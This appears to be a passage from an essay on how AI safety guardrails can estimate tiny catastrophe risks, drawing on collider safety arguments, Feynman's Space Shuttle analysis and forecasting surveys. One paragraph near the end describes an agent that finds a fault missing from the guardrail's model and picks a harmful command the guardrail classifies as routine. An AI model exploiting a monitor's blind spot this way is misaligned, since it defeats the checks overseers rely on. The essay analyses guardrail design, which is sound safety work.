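3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

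If each of the three layers had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the probability that all three would fail would be one in a million. Shared assumptions would raise that figure, as they do for the stages of an accident.

Risk estimates that don't allow for such failures can be absurdly small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 1e-40 at an Oxford conference. If the argument had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were also one in a trillion, the total would be 1e-24, which is 10^16 times as high as 1e-40.

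Some estimates of tiny probabilities are reliable, however. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. A lottery's organisers design the mechanism and can calculate its probabilities by counting the possible tickets.

### The Space Shuttle

The colliders' safety estimates are hard to check against outcomes, but the Space Shuttle's can be compared with a flight record. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery", since a chance of 1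 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. Two of those flights, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, ended with the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of 1.48%.

| Source | Estimated risk per flight | Additive error | Relative error | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
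|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0148 | 1,481 times too low | 0.00009% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 0.0048 | 1.5 times too low | 39% |

Both estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the observed rate. Management's additive error was about three times the engineers', but its relative error was a thousand times theirs. If management's estimate had been right, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

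Two losses are too few to determine the risk precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18% to 5.2%, still far above management's figure. Feynman was also writing after the first loss, and that loss may have influenced the engineers. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, although NASA had modified the Shuttle by then. One of those flights ended in a loss, a rate of 0.9%. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% under the engineers' estimate and 0.11% under management's.

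Even moderate doubt about management's argument would have raised its estimate about a hundredfold. Someone who gave the argument a 90% chance of being sound, and used the engineers' 1 in 100 if it was not, would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The observed rate was still about 15 times higher.

### How people estimate tiny probabilities

When there is no flight record, developers may have to ask people to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed and the risk if it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on such questions, held from June to October 2022. Experts on catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster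 put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

A sixfold disagreement is small compared with the effect of wording the question differently. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities, then asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*". The examples included a coin toss, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

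| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in *X*" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first extinction estimate is 50,000 times a refusal threshold of one in a million, and the second is 15 times below it. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. The examples may have drawn answers towards very small numbers, and the percentage format may have drawn them towards numbers between 1 and 99. Experts and superforecasters have usually thought more about probabilities and may be less susceptible. But even a shift a thousandth as large would change their answers by a factor of several hundred.

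There is no agreement on which format is better. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum comment on the institute's research plans, suggests that "1 in *X*" may be a more natural way to think about small probabilities. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in this format, because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. It recommends presenting the same number in several formats.

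The forum commenter also suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. The commenter argues that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about such small numbers. If so, people would mostly err toward caution by overestimating the risk. But the follow-up survey suggests that a question with enough examples of tiny probabilities can push answers far in the other direction. The institute has since said it is working on ways to improve low-probability forecasts.

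### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer far more questions than human experts can. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that the remaining task is to learn how far this success extends to other kinds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given a median of 2% on a similar question.

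A fivefold spread is modest for such a question, but agreement between models doesn't show they are right. Outcomes won't help much either, since a year without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a 0.01% forecast from a one-in-a-million forecast.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used panels of language models instead of human experts to make structured risk estimates, which reduced the time needed from months to minutes. In one comparison, the models' answers were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' answers were to each other. This is useful if the human panels are accurate, but a model that reproduces their answers will also reproduce any mistake they share.

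Greater capability can make forecasts of extremes worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change course, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes. They raised the upper end to follow aggressive extrapolations of the growth but left the lower end where it was. Giving the models knowledge of the field did not reliably correct this.

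The result depended on the scoring method. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts only on whether the quantity would pass a conventional cutoff, the more capable models appeared to do better. A score at one cutoff doesn't measure how far the forecast extends beyond it. The mistake resembles the one Ord and colleagues describe, since the forecasts seem to rely too heavily on one model of the future, in which growth continues. But here it leads to overestimates of extreme growth, and a guardrail that made this mistake would refuse too much.

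### Would a guardrail have to refuse everything?

If developers add the risk from a possible model flaw to every estimate, the guardrail may never approve anything. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and an action has a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. Every action then has an estimated risk of at least one in a million, so a guardrail that blocks actions at that threshold would block even saving a text file.

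*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter, a terrible enough possibility could rule out almost anything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be a good reply about AI development as a whole, but it doesn't help a guardrail that has to evaluate one action at a time.

Ord and colleagues reply more usefully that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, though nobody can prove it won't. *Not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A guardrail can likewise compare the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, as Scientist AI's does in log-odds.

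Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the risks of acting and abstaining if the guardrail's model is sound, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ the same risks if it is flawed. The risk added by acting is

*P*(*A*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *P*(not *A*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

Suppose acting adds a risk of 1e-9 if the model is sound, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the action is saving a text file, a flaw probably means the world is more dangerous than the model implies, whether or not the agent saves the file. If *r*₁ and *r*₀ are both 0.001, the second term is zero and the added risk is about 1e-9.

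Suppose the action is releasing a new microbe, and the possible flaw is in the biology used to conclude that the microbe is harmless. If the agent abstains, the microbe stays in the laboratory and the flaw does no harm. If *r*₁ is 0.001 and *r*₀ is zero, nothing cancels and the added risk is just over one in a million. The collider is similar, because the doubts about physics matter only if someone switches it on. To tell these cases apart, the guardrail has to determine which doubts apply to both options, using the model that may be flawed.

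The cancellation can also fail because of how an agent chooses its actions. Suppose one routine-looking command in a million would cause a catastrophe through a software fault missing from the guardrail's model, and another one in a million would prevent a catastrophe. For a command chosen at random, the two effects balance. But an agent that has found the fault and is trying to exploit it will choose a harmful command, and the guardrail will still classify it as routine.

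Even when the background risk cancels, the guardrail has to estimate it consistently for acting and abstaining. If the risk of abstaining is 0.01%, a 1% error in one of the two estimates is as large as the refusal threshold. A comparison in log-odds also becomes more permissive as the background risk rises, and doubt about the model that applies to both estimates raises that risk. If acting increases the risk from 1e-7 to 1e-5, and the guardrail adds 1e-4 to both figures to allow for flaws in its model, the increase in log-odds falls from 4.6 to 0.09.

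Experience can lower the risk from some flaws. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model has a flaw that would mean a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe on every action. With such a flaw, the chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a catastrophe would be less than one in 20,000. After 10,000 harmless actions, the chance that the model has the flaw would therefore fall to about 5e-8, and the risk it adds to each action would fall from 1e-6 to about 5e-11. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking a risk model against smaller, more common accidents. But if the flaw matters only in a situation that has not yet come up, 10,000 harmless actions leave its probability unchanged.
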